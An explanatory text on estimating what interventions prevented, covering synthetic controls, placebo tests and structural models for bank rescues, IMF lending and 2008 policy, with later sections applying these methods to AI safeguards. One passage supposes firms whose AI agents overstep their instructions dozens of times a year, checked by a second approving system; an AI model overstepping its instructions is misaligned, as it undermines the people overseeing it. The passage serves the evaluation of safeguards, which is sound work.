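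To estimate what the cash prevented, Carlson and his co-authors used the links between banks. Small banks kept reserves with larger ones, known as correspondents, and relied on them for cash. Citizens Bank was the only major correspondent in Florida to fail that year, and its failure made its client banks more likely to fail too. Carlson and his co-authors assumed that the failure of other correspondents would have done the same to their clients, and calculated how many of 205 banks would have failed between 20 July and 5 August:

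| Scenario | Failures |
|---|---|
| What happened | 8 |
| The two large Tampa banks fail | 14 |
| All major correspondents outside Jacksonville fail | 16 |
| All major correspondents fail | 61 |

The study concludes that about twice as many banks would have failed without the intervention. The 205 banks do not include the correspondents, so adding the two Tampa banks to the 14 gives 16, twice the eight that did fail.

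This estimate rests on two assumptions. One is that both Tampa banks would have failed. They lost 11% and 12% of their deposits on the first day of the run. At that rate, they would have used up their ready cash on the second day, and by about the sixth day they would have had nothing left to sell or borrow against. So they would probably have failed if the run had continued at that pace, but nobody knows whether it would have.

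The other assumption is that the clients of Citizens Bank failed because of their link to it. But they were also more exposed to the fruit fly, since 14 of the 20 were in quarantined counties, compared with 27 of the 50 client links of the two other Tampa banks. Carlson and his co-authors allowed for this, but with only one failed correspondent they cannot fully separate the damage done by its collapse from other troubles its clients shared, so the highest figure, 61 failures, is best read as a worst case.

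### Money market funds in 2008

On 19 September 2008, during the run on money market funds, the Treasury announced a guarantee for the funds and the Federal Reserve announced a lending facility for them. Withdrawals slowed that day, but the timing alone cannot show which measure caused the slowdown.

Duygan-Bump, Parkinson and colleagues (2010), in *How Effective Were the Federal Reserve Emergency Liquidity Facilities?*, separated the effects of the guarantee and the facility by using a difference in what they covered. The guarantee applied to almost everything the funds held, while the facility applied only to asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt backed by a pool of loans or other assets. The facility lent money to banks that bought this paper from the funds, so that the funds could pay investors who wanted to withdraw.

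Duygan-Bump and her co-authors compared yields on the commercial paper that the facility accepted with yields on ordinary commercial paper, which it did not accept, from the same financial institutions. After the facility opened, yields on the eligible paper fell by about 0.8 percentage points more than yields on the ordinary paper. Withdrawals also slowed more at funds that held more of the eligible paper.

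Comparing funds by what they already held reduces the bias that would come from comparing funds that used the facility with funds that did not. According to the Federal Reserve's *Asset-Backed Commercial Paper Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility (AMLF)*, the rules later required a fund to have had substantial withdrawals before the paper it sold could qualify. The rules therefore selected funds in trouble, so a comparison of users with non-users might have led to the mistaken conclusion that the facility caused withdrawals.

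Spillovers could still bias the comparison in either direction. A fund that could sell its eligible paper did not have to dump its other assets, so the facility would have lowered yields on ineligible paper too, hiding some of the benefit. But investors may also have switched from ineligible to eligible paper, raising yields on ineligible paper and exaggerating the benefit. Anadu, Cipriani and La Spada found a similar pattern for a successor facility in the COVID-19 crisis, with yields on ineligible securities also falling, but more slowly. That is consistent with a spillover that helped everyone, but the general recovery of markets would have had the same effect.

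Five Federal Reserve employees wrote the 2008 study, three of them from the Boston branch that ran the facility. The comparison of commercial paper from the same institution is still convincing evidence that the facility lowered borrowing costs in this market. It does not show how many funds would have collapsed with the guarantee alone.

### Counting the disasters themselves

Borrowing costs and temporary closures stand in for the disaster people fear. *The Impact of Bailouts on the Probability of Sovereign Debt Crises* (Balima and Sy, 2019) examines the disaster itself, a government's failure to pay its debts. It covers 106 developing countries from 1970 to 2016, with 115 defaults, and tests whether loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) made later defaults less likely. The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble, usually in return for policy changes.

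Selection is obvious here. Countries that had taken part in an IMF programme during the previous five years had foreign debts averaging 70% of their yearly output, while the others averaged 47%. Balima and Sy therefore gave more weight to countries without a programme that resembled those with one. After this weighting, the two groups had almost the same average debt, growth, reserves and debt payments, and were about equally likely to be parliamentary democracies. (An evaluator with only one treated country can use a related method, synthetic controls, to build a single comparison out of several others.)

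The preferred estimate is that a programme lowered the probability of default by about 1.3 percentage points a year, compared with an average of 3.5%. The data contain 1,652 country-years with a recent programme, so if the estimate is right, the programmes prevented about 22 defaults. Nobody could identify the 22 countries and years, because the effect in any one case is so small. The margin of error is wide, from almost no effect to about 2.7 points, or 44 defaults.

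There are reasons to doubt that the programmes reduced defaults at all. Before any weighting, countries with a recent programme defaulted in 2.7% of years and the others in about 4.3%. If weaker countries turn to the IMF, correcting for their weakness should widen this gap of 1.6 points, but the weighting narrowed it slightly. Perhaps the measures that Balima and Sy used for weighting predict default poorly. A government's willingness to pay may matter more, and a government that has decided to keep paying its creditors may also be more likely to sign an agreement with the IMF. The comparison would then credit the programmes with preventing defaults that the government's own decision prevented.

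Balima and Sy tried to deal with such hidden differences by using political reasons for joining a programme, such as how often a country votes with the IMF's main shareholders at the United Nations. They found a smaller but still favourable effect. However, countries that vote with these rich governments may also get other help from them, and controlling for foreign aid accounts for only part of it.

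Balima and Sy also report that an earlier study, Jorra (2012), found the opposite. Using 57 countries and a different method, it found that IMF programmes raised the probability of default by 1.5 to 2 points. Balima and Sy's sample is broader, but their study is an IMF working paper on the value of the IMF's own lending. The two studies leave it uncertain whether the programmes prevented any defaults. With only about 115 disasters in the data, a modest change in the countries or the method can reverse the result.

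### Effects that everyone shares

All these comparisons subtract any change that both groups shared. This is useful when the change came from something else, such as a national recession, but it also removes any effect the intervention had on both groups.

Suppose 40% of banks would fail in a panic. The government rescues half of the banks, and the panic ends. Failures drop to 10% among the rescued banks and, because the runs have stopped, to 15% among the rest. An evaluator who compares the two groups finds an effect of 5 percentage points. But the rescue lowered the failure rate by 30 points among the rescued banks and by 25 points among the rest.

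People who credit the 2008 rescue with preventing a depression have its effect on the whole economy in mind. Comparing the banks that received money with their rivals can show whether the money helped the recipients more, but not whether the rescue prevented a depression. Veronesi and Zingales's comparison with GE Capital had the same weakness.

It is also hard to infer a national effect from a local one. Richardson and Troost argue that the Depression might have taken a different course if the other regional banks had lent as Atlanta did. Jalil adds that Atlanta's reserves held steady during the panic, so the whole system would have had the reserves to follow the same policy. This is plausible for 1930, when the country had plenty of gold. But the dollar was tied to gold, and although lending by one district was too small to make investors doubt that tie, lending by all twelve might have.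 A comparison across one district's border cannot measure that risk, because it appears only when every district lends.

### Decoy servers and the PHP flaws

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws using AI models. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before sites were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

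SC Media UK wrote in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The decoys are a doubtful comparison group, even though they went without the fix and attackers broke into them while most real websites seemed to escape.

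The decoys do provide strong evidence that the flaws were dangerous in practice, because they showed that attackers had a working method and were using it within days. Most quiet periods lack such evidence.

Decoys are much less useful for measuring how many break-ins the fixes prevented. A researcher sets up a decoy to attract attacks and watches it closely, while a real site may have other defences, and its owner may not notice a break-in for months. The comparison uses recorded attacks on decoys and public reports about real sites, so some of the difference may come from how attacks were detected. The sites that limited access had that protection as well as the fixes, so the fixes cannot explain all of their safety.

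Spillovers could work in either direction. Once most sites have the fix, attackers gain less by searching the internet for vulnerable ones, so an unrepaired server may become safer. Attackers may instead concentrate on the servers that remain open, leaving the decoys worse off than if nobody had repaired anything.

A better experiment would use pairs of identical decoys and install the fix on one of each pair, chosen at random. The difference in break-ins would show how much the fix protected servers of that kind. To estimate the effect on real websites, an evaluator could compare those that installed the fix early with those that installed it late, using the same forensic checks on both. Late sites probably neglect other security work too, so it would help to have their records from before October. Neither comparison would show what attackers would have done if they had found the flaws first.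 That question requires a different counterfactual, in which the researchers never ran their audits.

### Different rules for AI

Governments and companies now follow different rules on AI, but some of the most obvious comparisons between them are unreliable because safeguards and harms can both cross borders. If California requires a developer to add a safeguard, the developer may well add it to the model that people use everywhere. Californians and Texans would then be equally safe, and comparing them would suggest that the law had done nothing. Someone in a country with weak rules can also attack a hospital in a country with strict ones.

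Comparisons work better when both the rule and its effects stay local. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023, while neighbouring countries kept it. An evaluator could compare everyday outcomes across these countries, such as how much work programmers finished, as long as few Italians bypassed the block. But catastrophes are far too rare for an evaluator to learn anything about their probability from one month in one country.

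Comparing AI developers again introduces selection bias. A company with more capable models has more reason to adopt strict safeguards, but its models can also do more damage when they misbehave. It may therefore have more serious incidents than a weaker rival with no safeguards. An evaluator would need to compare how each company's incidents changed after it adopted a safeguard, and allow for the new models both released in the meantime.

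## Building a comparison from several cases: synthetic controls

The two halves of Mississippi were a close match, but most treated cases have no match that close. If a whole country rescues its banks, for example, no other country has quite the same industries, debts and recent growth. Economists can instead combine several imperfect matches into a better one, called a synthetic control. This is a weighted average of untreated cases, with the weights chosen to match the treated case as it was before the intervention. The untreated cases available for the average are called the donor pool.

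Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller set out the usual procedure in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*. The evaluator chooses the donors and weights them so that their average matches the treated case as closely as possible before the intervention. She then applies the same weights to the donors' later outcomes. The estimated effect is the gap between the treated case's outcome and this weighted average.

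### An example with three donors

Suppose a banking panic hits four countries. Home rescues its banks, while A, B and C do not. The table gives each country's unemployment rate in percent.

| | A | B | C | Home | Half A, 30% B, 20% C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before the rescue | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Two years before | 5 | 7 | 10 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| One year before | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
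| One year after | 10 | 14 | 11 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| Two years after | 9 | 13 | 12 | 9.8 | 10.8 |

No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to one. Within those limits, a computer searches for the weights that make the gaps before the rescue as small as possible. The usual measure is the sum of each year's squared gap. Country A alone gives a sum of 5.76, an equal mix of all three countries gives about 0.74, and the mix in the last column gives zero.

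A year after the rescue, this mix has unemployment of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 14 + 0.2 × 11 = 11.4%. Home has 9.0%, so the rescue kept unemployment an estimated 2.4 points lower. Two years after the rescue, the gap has narrowed to 1 point. Comparing Home with a single country would have given a first-year estimate of 1 point using A, 5 using B or 2 using C.

The limits on the weights keep the mix between the highest donor and the lowest. If Home's unemployment had been 3% before the rescue, no mix of these countries could have matched it. Abadie and his co-authors recommend against using the method when the match is poor.

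A good match can also happen by chance. With three donors, the evaluator chooses two weights, and the third is whatever remains. Two free weights are enough to match any two years exactly, as long as Home lies within the donors' range. In the example, only the agreement in the third year is evidence that the mix behaves like Home. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, warns that this danger grows with the number of donors and says that a close match over a long period is the best protection.

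One of his examples passes a harder test. To study the effect of German reunification in 1990, he and his co-authors built a synthetic West Germany that was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. The only income figure they used to choose the weights was average output per person in 1981–90, yet the mix followed West German output closely back to 1960.

### Placebo tests

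Some gap would appear even after a useless intervention, because no mix of donors predicts perfectly. To find out how large a gap to expect, the evaluator pretends that each donor in turn was the treated case, builds a synthetic control for it from the others, and measures its gap. Economists call this a placebo test. Some donors are hard to match even before the intervention, so Abadie and his co-authors divide each case's typical gap after the intervention by its typical gap before, then rank all the cases by this ratio.

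The p-value is the share of all cases, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated case's. With ten donors there are eleven cases, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, however well the intervention worked. Researchers usually want a p-value of 0.05 or less, which requires at least 19 donors. In the example with three donors, the p-value could not go below 0.25.

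A p-value of 1/11 is the probability that the treated case would rank first if the intervention did nothing and every case had been equally likely to receive it. Officials rarely choose at random where to intervene, so although a low p-value is good evidence that something unusual happened in the treated case, the evaluator still has to argue that the intervention caused it.

Abadie and his co-authors first used this test on a tobacco programme that Californians voted for in 1988. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and spent part of the money on anti-smoking campaigns. Eleven other states brought in large programmes or steep tax rises over the following years, so the researchers left them out of the donor pool, which then had 38 states. A mix of five of these (Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut) had cigarette sales of 91.6 packs per person in 1988, compared with 90.1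 in California and an average of 114.2 across all 38. By 2000, annual sales per person were about 26 packs lower in California than in the mix.

Mendez (2026), in *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata*, repeated the analysis and got a p-value of 0.026 (1/39), the lowest possible with 38 donors.

### IMF rescues from 1970 to 2013

The IMF lends to many countries in financial crises but not to all of them, so an evaluator can use those that received no loan as donors. Kuruc (2022), in *Are IMF rescue packages effective?*, built a synthetic control for each crisis in which the IMF stepped in. He found that over the first five years, output was higher than in the synthetic controls by an average of nearly 2% of GDP a year.

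Looking only at growth after a loan would overstate how much the IMF helped. Growth falls in the years before a typical loan, is lowest when the loan begins and then rises steeply. In the 2021 manuscript of the article, Kuruc finds a similar pattern around financial crises whether or not the IMF lends. Many of the borrowing countries would have improved anyway, like the neighbourhood that got street lights after an unusually bad year.

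Kuruc started from a standard catalogue of banking crises, currency crises (in which a currency loses at least 30% against the dollar) and government debt crises. In 149 of them, an IMF programme began in the year of the crisis or the year after. Another 120 had no programme. He dropped untreated crises if a programme began the year before or two years after, because those countries had been partly treated.

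He then gave each treated crisis its own donor pool. A donor had to have had the same type of crisis, and its growth had to be within 9 percentage points of the treated country's in each of the six years ending with the crisis year. Without the limit on growth, the weighting could match a mild slowdown by mixing a boom with a collapse, and such mixtures predict badly. He chose the weights on the remaining donors that best matched the treated country's six growth rates.

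No donor qualified for 31 of the 149 treated crises, including Russia in 1998, Argentina in 2001 and Iceland in 2008, so the main estimate leaves out some of the most severe collapses. When Kuruc allowed donors with any type of crisis, he had to drop only eight treated crises, and the result was similar.

In the remaining 118 crises, the countries with IMF programmes pulled ahead of their synthetic controls immediately. Their lead peaked in the third year, when output was about 2.8% higher than it would otherwise have been, and had almost vanished by the sixth because the untreated countries caught up. The programmes seem to have sped up recovery without making countries richer in the long run. An evaluator who looked only at the sixth year would have missed the earlier gain.

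The gain added up over the years to 8.7% of one year's GDP. The loans averaged 3.3% of GDP, so each dollar the IMF made available was associated with about $2.60 of extra output. Most of the gain came from banking crises, at 18.8% of GDP, compared with 12.2% in debt crises and 0.3% in currency crises. These differences are too uncertain to rely on, because each group contains few crises and individual recoveries vary widely.

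Kuruc ran placebo tests by building synthetic controls for untreated crises, where the true effect of the IMF is zero, and comparing growth over the following three years. The estimates were typically wrong by about 12 percentage points, roughly four times the effect he was looking for, so the method cannot tell whether the IMF helped any single country. He can detect an effect of 2.8% only because averaging over 118 crises reduces the typical error to about 1.1 points. The real error is somewhat larger, since many of the synthetic controls share donors.

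### Did the IMF choose countries that would have recovered anyway?

The IMF lends only to countries it expects to repay their loans. If it could tell which ones were about to recover, Kuruc's comparison would attribute to the loans recoveries that would have happened without them. Matching on past growth would not remove this problem, because the IMF may have had information that past growth did not reflect.

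Kuruc tested this using the forecasts that the IMF has published for each country every spring and autumn since 1990. He checked whether forecasts from the year of each crisis predicted the strength of the recovery, after allowing for the type of crisis and for growth in that year. The figures below show how much extra growth went with each extra point of forecast growth. The figure would be 1 for a perfectly informed forecaster and 0 for one who knew only the basic facts of the crisis.

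| Growth over | Spring forecast | Autumn forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One year | −0.17 | 0.23 |
| Two years | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Three years | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The IMF had some ability to pick out strong recoveries. Kuruc concludes that it had little, which is fair for the spring forecasts, none of which is clearly different from zero. But the three-year autumn forecast is statistically significant, and the estimated effect peaks in the third year. With a different source for GDP, the three-year forecasts from both seasons are significant.

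What the IMF knew about countries' prospects probably does not explain the whole effect. If an extra point of forecast growth goes with 0.35 points of actual growth, the IMF would have had to forecast 8 points more growth over three years for the countries it lent to than for others in similar crises. Even at the top of that estimate's margin of error, the gap would have to be about 4 points. A gap that large between crises that looked alike seems unlikely, though the IMF's staff may have known things they left out of the published forecasts.

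Governments also choose whether to ask the IMF for help. Those that ask may be ready to deal with the crisis, and their countries might have recovered quickly without the loan. If so, we would expect the largest gains in well-governed countries. Kuruc finds larger gains where governance was weaker, which is reassuring, but the pattern could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

### How far the estimate moved

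In a 2018 draft with the same title, Kuruc had applied the same method to a slightly shorter period and found a smaller effect.

| | 2018 draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Crises studied | 1975–2010 | 1970–2013 |
| Largest gain in output | 1–2%, in years two and three | 2.8%, in year three |
| Years four and five | Smaller gains that depended on the details of the method | Treated countries still ahead |
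| Total gain | 4–5% of a year's GDP | 8.7% of a year's GDP |

Between the two versions, Kuruc switched to a newer catalogue of crises and changed his main source of growth figures. The estimated effect had the same direction and still rose and then faded, but its total nearly doubled. In the later version, he reran the analysis in about a dozen ways, such as with wider growth limits or without rich countries as donors, and got similar results. Those reruns mostly used the same data, so the difference between the two versions is a better guide to how uncertain the size of the effect is.

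Several earlier economists had found that IMF lending harms growth. Kuruc argues that they mixed crisis loans with long-term programmes and averaged growth over several years, which would hide a gain that comes quickly and fades. That is plausible, and comparing crises with other crises improves on their approach. On his evidence, IMF rescues probably speed up recovery, though the effect could be half his final estimate.

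### Storms and earthquakes

Natural disasters make a cleaner test than financial crises, because a government that asks for help after a financial crisis has partly caused it. Juarros and Mochizuki (2026), in *The Macro-Fiscal Impacts of Post-Disaster IMF Financing*, used synthetic controls to study emergency loans that the IMF makes after disasters without requiring a full programme of reforms. Between 2001 and 2019, the IMF made 19 of these loans, averaging 0.9% of GDP, to 16 countries, most of them small islands.

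Juarros and Mochizuki limited their donors to disasters that did similar damage in similar economies. They found that countries that received IMF loans recovered faster, and that each dollar lent was associated with more than a dollar of extra output. For loans of this size, that means a total gain of at least about 0.9% of GDP. These governments also ran larger deficits and ended up with more public debt.

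The result agrees with Kuruc's, and the reason for the loan is easier to separate from the quality of the government. But even after a hurricane, governments choose whether to ask the IMF for a loan. Those that don't ask may have insurance or a generous ally, in which case the comparison countries also had help and the study would understate the loans' effect. An energetic government might also be quicker both to apply and to rebuild, which would make the study overstate the effect. With only 19 loans, a few unusual recoveries could change the average. Like Balima and Sy's study of IMF loans and defaults, this is also an IMF working paper about the IMF's own lending.

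### Why the rescue of 2008 has no clean donors

Donors have to face the same shock as the treated case but go without the intervention. Hardly any country met both conditions in 2008. Nearly all the countries hit hardest by the panic rescued their banks, and the countries that didn't mostly had banks in little danger.

Kuruc's list of untreated crises includes the United States and Britain in 2007 and Germany in 2008, which were untreated only in the sense that the IMF did not lend to them. All three received zero weight, so they do not distort his estimate. But some donors that did receive weight, such as Kazakhstan and Luxembourg in 2008, had also propped up their banks. His study therefore estimates what the IMF added to whatever governments were doing themselves, not the value of a rescue compared with no rescue.

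Even a country that did nothing in 2008 would have been a poor donor for the United States, because the American rescue helped other countries too. The Federal Reserve lent dollars to foreign central banks, and exporters gained if the rescue kept American demand up. Without the rescue, the donors would have done worse too, so a synthetic control built from them would make the rescue look less useful than it was.

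The size of the shock is another obstacle. No country scored worse than the United States on the Romers' index of credit disruption, and a weighted average of countries cannot score worse than its worst member. Unless another country scored just as badly, any weighted average of the others would represent a milder crisis.

An evaluator could look for donors in other decades, as Kuruc does when he compares crises many years apart, but those donors may have faced different conditions. A country whose banks failed in the early 1990s could still sell its goods to healthy economies abroad, whereas in 2009 world trade collapsed and nearly every economy was in trouble at once. Synthetic controls are more useful for narrower questions about 2008, such as whether a country that guaranteed its banks' debts a few weeks before its neighbours had fewer withdrawals in those weeks.

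### A global AI catastrophe

No donors can exist for a catastrophe that would affect everyone. If one country's law stopped its companies from building an AI system that would have killed people worldwide, the law would save every other country too, so the gap between that country and its synthetic control would be zero.

The record before the law would not help either. Every country has had zero AI catastrophes in every year so far, so any set of weights gives a perfect match. An evaluator would have no reason to prefer one mix to another and could not use the match to estimate how the treated country would have fared without the law.

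Synthetic controls can therefore help only with smaller harms that occur often and vary from place to place. Evidence about these harms is relevant to a catastrophe only if the same safeguard would work against both.

### Where AI could supply donors

Countries are obvious candidates for a synthetic control when they adopt different rules. For example, one country might require the makers of voice-cloning software to check that the person whose voice they copy has agreed. An evaluator could measure the monthly number of cloned-voice scams per 100,000 people. To build a synthetic control, she would need this figure for several years before the rule, from about 20 other countries whose police define and record such scams in the same way. She would also need the dates of any similar rules elsewhere, so that she could exclude the countries that adopted them, as Abadie and his co-authors excluded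 eleven American states. If the software makers responded by adding the check worldwide, no unaffected countries would remain for the comparison.

Companies may be more promising, because there are many of them and they rarely adopt a safeguard on the same day. Suppose several hundred firms use AI agents, and some begin requiring a second system to approve each risky action before an agent carries it out. Firms that have not yet added this check can serve as donors for those that have.

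Whether this would work depends on the number of incidents. Suppose a firm's agents overstep their instructions 48 times a year, and the safeguard halves that. The firm would record about 24 fewer incidents than its synthetic control. If it had three similar donors with the weights from the example of Home, chance would typically move the gap by about 8, so the effect would stand out. At a firm with four incidents a year, the safeguard would prevent two, and chance would typically move the gap by more than that. The evaluator would then have to average over many cases, as Kuruc did. With 30 such firms, the typical error in the average would fall to about 0.4 incidents per firm, provided the firms' errors were independent.

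The firms would need to count incidents the same way and start counting well before anyone adopted the safeguard. The evaluator would need to know which models the agents ran on and when those changed, as well as hours of use and the level of monitoring. The approval step is a form of monitoring, so it would be better to have the same outside reviewers check a sample of logs from every firm.

A single developer could also compare different kinds of misuse. Suppose it installs a filter that blocks requests for help writing malware. The filter doesn't target fraud, spam or harassment, but these would respond to many of the same changes as malware misuse, such as user growth and the release of more capable models. A weighted average of these other kinds of misuse, chosen to match the malware record before the filter, could therefore estimate how much malware misuse would have occurred without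 it. The estimate would be wrong if people blocked by the filter switched to fraud, because the filter would then raise the average.

In any of these designs, the weights depend only on earlier data, so the evaluator can calculate and publish them before she sees any results. Nobody could then accuse her of trying different mixes until one gave the answer she wanted. But donors stop being useful for comparison once they adopt similar measures themselves. Abadie and his co-authors ended their study in 2000 because many other states were adopting measures against smoking by then. Other firms are likely to copy a safeguard if it works, and once they all have it, no firms are left to compare with.

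## Simulating the world without the intervention: structural models

When an intervention reaches a whole country, an evaluator may have no unaffected group to compare against. She can instead build a model of how the economy works and run it without the intervention. A structural model is a set of equations, each describing one piece of behaviour, such as how much businesses invest at a given interest rate. Because the equations cover the whole economy, the model can include shared effects that comparisons between banks or regions miss. But the estimate of each shared effect depends on an equation the modeller chose.

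### A model with two equations

Suppose a panic raises the credit spread, and a higher spread reduces output. The government puts $200 billion of capital into the banks. Afterwards the spread is 1 percentage point, and output is 2% below normal. A very small model of these events is

spread = panic − b × capital

loss of output = 2 × spread

Capital is measured in hundreds of billions of dollars, so it equals 2 here, and b is the number of points that each $100 billion takes off the spread. The evaluator fits the model by estimating b, and the 2 in the second equation, from past data. Suppose she finds that b is 1. She can't observe the panic, but she can solve for it. If the spread was 1 point with the capital in place, the panic must have added 3 points.

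She then removes the intervention by setting the capital to zero, keeps the panic at 3, and runs the model again. Now the spread is 3 points and output falls by 6%, so the rescue averted a loss of 4% of output. Other values of b give other answers:

| b | Panic that fits the facts | Loss of output without the rescue | Loss averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 1 | 3 | 6% | 4% |
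| 1.5 | 4 | 8% | 6% |

Every row reproduces exactly what happened, so we cannot tell from the outcome which row is right. A forecaster's model may have hundreds of equations, but its estimate of a rescue's effect depends heavily on the few that connect the rescue to the harm.

### Four versions of the Great Recession

Blinder and Zandi (2010), in *How the Great Recession Was Brought to an End*, used the forecasting model of Moody's Analytics, the firm where Zandi is chief economist. They ran it once with all the policies the government adopted, once without the financial policies, once without the fiscal stimulus (tax cuts and extra public spending), and once with neither. The financial policies included the TARP capital, the guarantee of bank debt, the Federal Reserve's emergency lending and bond purchases, and the stress tests of 2009, in which regulators checked whether the 19 largest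 banks could survive a deeper slump.

Five years later they repeated the exercise with a revised model and more data in CBPP's *The Financial Crisis* (2015). CBPP is the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, an American think tank. In all the 2015 scenarios, the Federal Reserve still cuts its ordinary interest rate as far as zero, and spending on things like unemployment benefits still rises automatically. The results were:

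| Scenario | Fall in output from peak to trough | Peak unemployment | Output in 2011, compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | 4% | 10% | |
| No fiscal stimulus | almost 6% | almost 11% | $484 billion lower |
| No financial policies | 6.5% | almost 12.5% | $888 billion lower |
| Neither | almost 14% | almost 16% | $2,101 billion lower |

Without either set of policies, the economy would have shrunk for more than three years and lost over 17 million jobs, about twice the actual loss. The 2010 version estimated a fall in output of about 12%, a loss of 16.6 million jobs and peak unemployment of 16.5%. The figures changed little, which is mildly reassuring, but they come from the same two economists and two versions of the same model.

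The 2015 study also helps answer Baker's objection that the original study compared the rescue with doing nothing. One of its four new scenarios removes only the TARP capital and the stress tests, while the Federal Reserve keeps lending. In that scenario, output in 2011 is about 4% lower than it actually was, and unemployment is 11.1% instead of 8.9%. The scenario still differs from Baker's plan, because the weak banks stay open and cut their lending, whereas he wanted officials to take them over.

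### From bank capital to output

In the 2010 version, capital affects the economy in four steps:

1. The government puts capital into banks, or the stress tests push them to raise it from investors.
2. The extra capital lowers the TED spread. Late payments on bank loans raise it, and so does the collapse of financial firms.
3. A lower spread reduces the interest on credit cards and some mortgages. It also makes banks more willing to lend to businesses and builders.
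4. Households spend more, builders start more homes and businesses invest more, so output rises.

The second step is the weakest. By July 2010 the TED spread had fallen to about a quarter of a point. Blinder and Zandi recognised that the key question was how much of the fall in credit spreads to attribute to the policies. They could not answer it with the model as it stood, so they added the capital raised through TARP and the stress tests to the equation for the TED spread.

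That capital was zero until October 2008, when the panic was at its worst, and it grew over the following months while the panic faded. The link between capital and the spread therefore comes from the same crisis the model is used to evaluate. An equation fitted to those months cannot easily separate the effect of the capital from the effects of other changes at the time.

If the estimated effect of the capital includes the effect of the guarantee of bank debt, the estimate for all the financial policies together may still be about right. But if the panic was partly subsiding on its own, the combined estimate includes that too and is too high. In the two-equation model, this is the mistake of setting b to 1 when its true value is 0.5.

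The CBPP version relies less on a single crisis. Bank capital now has its effect partly through an index of how sharply investors expect share prices to move, used as a measure of fear. In the equation for this index, which uses data from 1978 to 2014, better-capitalised banks are associated with less fear, but the equation explains only 38% of the variation in the index. The effect of the emergency lending and guarantees still comes from a variable specific to the crisis.

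Another simplification in the 2010 model made the rescue look less useful than it was. The model held economic growth in other countries fixed, so a collapse in the American economy didn't weaken the countries that bought its exports. Blinder and Zandi acknowledged that this made the simulated slump without the policies too mild, and the later version allowed the slump to spread to the rest of the world.

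### Why the parts do not add up to the whole

In 2011, the financial policies were worth $888 billion and the stimulus $484 billion, a sum of $1,372 billion, but removing both costs $2,101 billion. The remaining $729 billion, or 35% of the combined loss, can't be attributed to either one alone.

This is in small part because the total seems to include the rescue of the car industry, which the study treats as neither fiscal nor financial policy. In the model, the rescue's effect on jobs peaked at 800,000 in mid-2010. But the gap in jobs between the total and the two parts combined was about 1.3 million in 2010 and 2.6 million in 2011, so the rescue cannot explain all of it.

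Blinder and Zandi say the gap arises because the policies reinforce each other. For example, a tax credit for home buyers raises house prices and so reduces foreclosures. Banks then lose less money, which helps the financial policies work.

This explanation does not fit their figures. If two policies reinforce each other, removing either one also removes some of the other's benefit, so the two separate losses add up to more than the loss from removing both. A safe that needs two keys works this way, because losing either key means losing access to everything inside. In the 2011 figures, removing both the stimulus and the financial policies does more damage than the two separate removals added together. This happens when each is a backup for the other, like the engines of an aircraft that can fly on one. The financial policies are worth $888 billion if the stimulus goes ahead, but about $1,617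 billion if it does not.

The most likely reason is that damage in the model grows faster than the shock. The CBPP version describes market fear as having an outsize effect on interest rates and the dollar. The economy has a bad recession if one set of policies is in place, but if neither is, fear and falling output reinforce each other for years.

So the value of the bank rescue depends on what else we imagine officials doing. The lower figure is the right one for deciding whether to add a bank rescue to a stimulus that is going ahead anyway. The same problem can arise with AI safeguards. If a developer has both a filter and a monitoring system, removing one at a time may suggest that neither matters much, even if removing both would be disastrous.

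### Estimates made before the event

Some critics say that models like this one assume their conclusion. The estimates of what the stimulus achieved do not depend on what happened after it was enacted, so they could have been made beforehand. Blinder and Zandi concede this in the CBPP study.

Their estimates for the stimulus rest on multipliers, which give the extra output from each extra dollar of spending. The model's multiplier for infrastructure in early 2009 is 1.57, so the model estimates that $100 billion of infrastructure spending adds $157 billion to output within a year, regardless of what actually happened in 2009 or 2010.

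The Obama administration said the stimulus would keep unemployment below 8%, but the rate reached 10%. Blinder and Zandi reply that unemployment had already reached about 8% before the stimulus could have had any effect, and that forecasters had underestimated the slump. This is a fair defence of the policy, but it also shows how an evaluator can keep a structural model after a bad outcome, because she can always infer that the shock was worse than she had thought.

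Their better reply is that other economists tested the stimulus by comparing American states. James Feyrer and Bruce Sacerdote adjusted for the fact that states in deeper trouble received more money. They found that education grants to states created hardly any jobs, but that the rest of the stimulus created them at about the rate the models predict. Daniel Wilson found broadly similar results, as did Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues. The main exception was a study by Timothy Conley and Bill Dupor, which found many more government jobs but little or no gain in private ones.

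Most of these studies support the model's multipliers, but they cover only the stimulus, which on its own accounts for 23% of the $2,101 billion. The financial policies were national, so comparing states cannot test most of their effect.

### When behaviour changes with the policy

Fort Knox, where the United States keeps much of its gold, has never been robbed. Thieves stay away because of the guards, and would behave differently if the guards left. A statistician who compared the number of guards with the number of robberies each year might find no connection, and wrongly suggest dismissing the guards.

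In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that the relationships in past economic data depend on the policies people expected at the time. If the policy changes, people change their behaviour, and equations that fitted the past may no longer hold. This argument, now known as the Lucas critique, also applies to an evaluator's counterfactual, because removing an intervention from a model changes the policy.

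In the Moody's model, for example, businesses respond to higher credit spreads much as they did in earlier decades. During most of those decades, they could expect the authorities to act in a serious crisis. If officials had done nothing for three years, businesses might have hoarded cash and invested far less at the same spread, which would have made the slump even worse than the model suggests. But banks that had given up hope of a rescue might also have made the slump milder by trying harder to sell assets or find private investors, as Morgan Stanley did with Mitsubishi.

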